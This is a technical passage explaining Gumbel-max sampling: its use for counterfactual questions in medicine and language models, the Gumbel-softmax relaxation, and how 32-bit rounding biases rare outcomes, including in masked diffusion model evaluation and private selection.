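Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, use shared noise to answer questions about individual cases, such as whether a patient who died would have lived with another treatment. They start with a model that gives the probability of each outcome under each treatment, and assume that the Gumbel-max rule produced the real outcome. They then draw noise consistent with that outcome (by drawing the winner's total first, as described earlier) and apply the same noise to the probabilities for the other treatment.

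If $p$ in our example describes the treatment the patient received and $q$ describes the alternative, the results are as follows.

| Observed outcome | Would have been 1 | Would have been 2 | Would have been 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.138 | 0.462 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.769 | 0.231 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The zeros illustrate a property that Oberst and Sontag call counterfactual stability. With the noise fixed, outcome $j$ can replace the observed outcome $i$ only if $j$'s probability rises by a larger factor than $i$'s. Outcome 3's probability rises by the largest factor, so a patient who had outcome 3 would still have had it under the changed probabilities.

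Interval-cutting with a shared uniform number does not always have this property. In Oberst and Sontag's example, four outcomes have probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and the alternative treatment changes them to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. If we lay the pieces out in order, a patient who had outcome 2 would always have had outcome 3 under the alternative treatment, although outcome 2 is as likely as before and outcome 3 is less likely. If we swap the last two pieces, the same patient would have had outcome 4.

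The main objection is that we can't determine from the probabilities which method is right. Every method in the next table reproduces both $p$ and $q$ exactly, so measuring how often each outcome follows each treatment can't distinguish between the methods.

| Method | Chance that both samples agree | If outcome 2 occurred, chance of 3 instead |
|---|---|---|
| Separate noise | 0.290 | 0.500 |
| Interval-cutting, order 1, 2, 3 | 0.400 | 1 |
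| Interval-cutting, order 2, 1, 3 | 0.700 | 0 |
| Shared Gumbel noise | 0.631 | 0.231 |

Counterfactual stability rules out only separate noise, which can turn outcome 3 into outcome 1. Both versions of interval-cutting satisfy it for this pair of distributions, yet they give different results from each other and from Gumbel noise. Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that no data can test their assumption. They leave open whether some other mechanism satisfies stability for every set of distributions.

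They present the method as a way to find cases worth examining, which is a more modest and convincing use. In a simulation of sepsis, they learned a model and a treatment policy from 1,000 patients, with blood glucose and diabetes hidden from the model. Standard estimates rated the new policy above the existing one, although it was worse. The average over counterfactual outcomes was just as misleading. But the method picked out the 10 percent of patients who had died and whom the model expected to have survived under the new policy. One such patient's full record showed that the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low.

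In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) ask what a sentence would have been if the language model had been modified before generating it. They infer noise that could have produced the original sentence, then run the modified model with the same noise. They found that modifications meant to be narrow had side effects. For example, changes aimed at gender also altered unrelated text.

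They defend Gumbel noise by appealing to Thurstone's model. If we accept that model, Yellott's theorem shows that only Gumbel noise gives softmax probabilities for all scores. But the theorem doesn't justify the model itself, and Ravfogel and colleagues describe their choice mainly as following precedent. There is a better argument for language models, because the sampler is known software, whereas we know nothing comparable about patients. If the sampler used the Gumbel-max rule, keeping the noise fixed reproduces what it would have done with the same seed.

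With fixed noise, the winner changes abruptly as the scores change, so gradient-based training can't adjust the scores. The Gumbel-softmax relaxation, which Huijben and colleagues review, avoids this by replacing the argmax with a softmax of the totals divided by a temperature. At temperature 1, the hand-worked draw becomes the proportions 0.090, 0.826 and 0.084. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, use such proportions to feed a language model a random blend of tokens at each reasoning step, and report better results than with single tokens or blends without noise.

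### Rounded noise has a highest value

A typical 32-bit program draws $U$ from the multiples of $2^{-24}$ between 0 and 1. The largest value below 1, $1 - 2^{-24}$, gives noise of 16.64, and the smallest above 0, $2^{-24}$, gives -2.81, whereas true Gumbel noise is unbounded. An option whose log-probability trails another's by more than 19.4 can therefore win only if the program draws exactly 0 for its rival. An option 19.4 behind has about four billionths of its rival's weight.

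The errors start well before that point. In the race between alarms, an option with weight $w$ rings at time $-\log U/w$, and on this grid $-\log U$ is never less than $\delta = 2^{-24}$, about $6 \times 10^{-8}$. The alarm of a very unlikely option can therefore never ring very early, which is the only way it could win. Suppose an option of small probability $\pi$ competes with a single, almost certain one. Adding up over the grid points $U = 1 - k\delta$, the rare option wins with probability of about

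$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \delta e^{-k\delta/\pi} = \frac{\delta}{e^{\delta/\pi} - 1}.$$

| True probability | Share of its wins that remain |
|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.997 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.970 |
| $10^{-7}$ | 0.731 |
| $10^{-8}$ | 0.015 |
| $10^{-9}$ | 0 |

This hardly matters for a single choice, because each rare option loses at most about $\delta/2$ of probability. Even with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, the total loss is less than half a percent.

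### How rounding misled the evaluation of masked diffusion models

Zheng and colleagues found a case where these errors accumulate. A masked diffusion model starts with every position in a text masked and fills the positions in over many steps. At each step, the program samples for every masked position, and each is by far most likely to stay masked. With 10,000 steps, a word that the model considers 0.1 percent likely has a probability of only about $10^{-7}$ at the first step. The grid reduces that probability by more than a quarter.

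Earlier work had found that these models reached lower perplexity than ordinary language models if they used enough steps. Perplexity is low when another language model predicts the text well. With 50,000 steps, perplexity fell below 15, but the text had degenerated into repetition, which is easy to predict. In one case it was the word "lane" repeated over and over.

To find the cause, Zheng and colleagues generated eight texts in each of three ways, using 2,048 steps per text and changing only the sampling code. The third way used 64-bit numbers but rescaled the uniform numbers so that the noise had the same upper limit as with 32-bit numbers. Entropy here measures the variety of tokens in a text.

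| Numbers used for sampling | Entropy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 5.17 | 31.24 |
| 64-bit | 5.66 | 126.11 |
| 64-bit, noise limited to 16.64 | 5.12 | 28.64 |

Restoring the limit brought back almost the whole effect. Even with so few texts, this is strong evidence that the missing large noise values caused it. With accurate sampling, the masked diffusion models had a perplexity of around 100, compared with less than 40 for an ordinary language model of the same size.

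They also derived a formula for the distorted probabilities, treating the noise as a Gumbel variable cut off at its highest value. Under this formula, the cut-off always increases the odds of a likelier option against a less likely one, as a lower temperature would. The rare option above, at a probability of $10^{-7}$, keeps 55 percent of its wins under the formula, compared with 73 percent on the grid. A clean cut-off is therefore slightly worse than real 32-bit rounding. The perplexities in the table differ in the same direction, but with only eight texts that could be chance.

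According to Zheng and colleagues, the distortion lowers variety at each position, but the main problem is that it also changes which positions get filled first. Unlikely words lose more to rounding than likely ones, so a position with many plausible words, each unlikely on its own, tends to stay masked for longer than one where the model is confident in a single word. When the researchers chose the next position at random and sampled a word only for that position, 32-bit numbers worked almost as well as 64-bit. Ordinary language models also sample one token at a time and show no noticeable problem.

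### What programs do about it

The simplest remedy is to use 64-bit numbers, which raise the highest noise value to 36.74. *Auto-Regressive Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) uses them for all the masked diffusion models in its experiments, citing Zheng and colleagues. According to the documentation for JAX's sampling function, the default 32-bit setting is biased for probabilities below about $10^{-7}$, in line with the table above. An optional setting lowers this limit to about $10^{-14}$ but takes roughly twice the computation.

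FlashSampling generates its noise in 32-bit precision, which should be accurate enough for one token at a time. Ruiz and colleagues found no significant error in ten million samples from a vocabulary of 128,000. But when they replaced the standard logarithm with a faster, approximate one, they found a significant error in a test of the same size (p = 0.0004), so they don't offer the faster version.

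One of their recommendations needs care. To avoid infinite noise, they suggest turning a random 32-bit integer $r$ into

$$U = \frac{r+1}{2^{32}+1},$$

which lies strictly between 0 and 1. If a program stores the result as a 32-bit floating-point number, however, the 128 largest values of $r$ round to exactly 1, and the noise is infinite. With 151,936 options, this would happen about once in every 220 choices, and the affected option would win whatever its score. Their own code passed its tests, so it presumably avoids this. A program that copies the formula should compute both $U$ and the logarithms in 64-bit, or replace any $U$ that equals 1 with the next value below.

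Private selection has a stricter requirement. Suppose an option trails by slightly more than 19.4 in one dataset and slightly less in another that differs by one person. With 32-bit noise, it can never win in the first dataset but occasionally wins in the second. No finite $\varepsilon$ can bound the ratio of these two probabilities, because it is infinite. Using 64-bit numbers raises the cut-off to about 40.3 but doesn't remove it. The usual solution is a slightly weaker guarantee that allows the probabilities to differ by a further small amount, as Fast-MWEM's guarantee already does.
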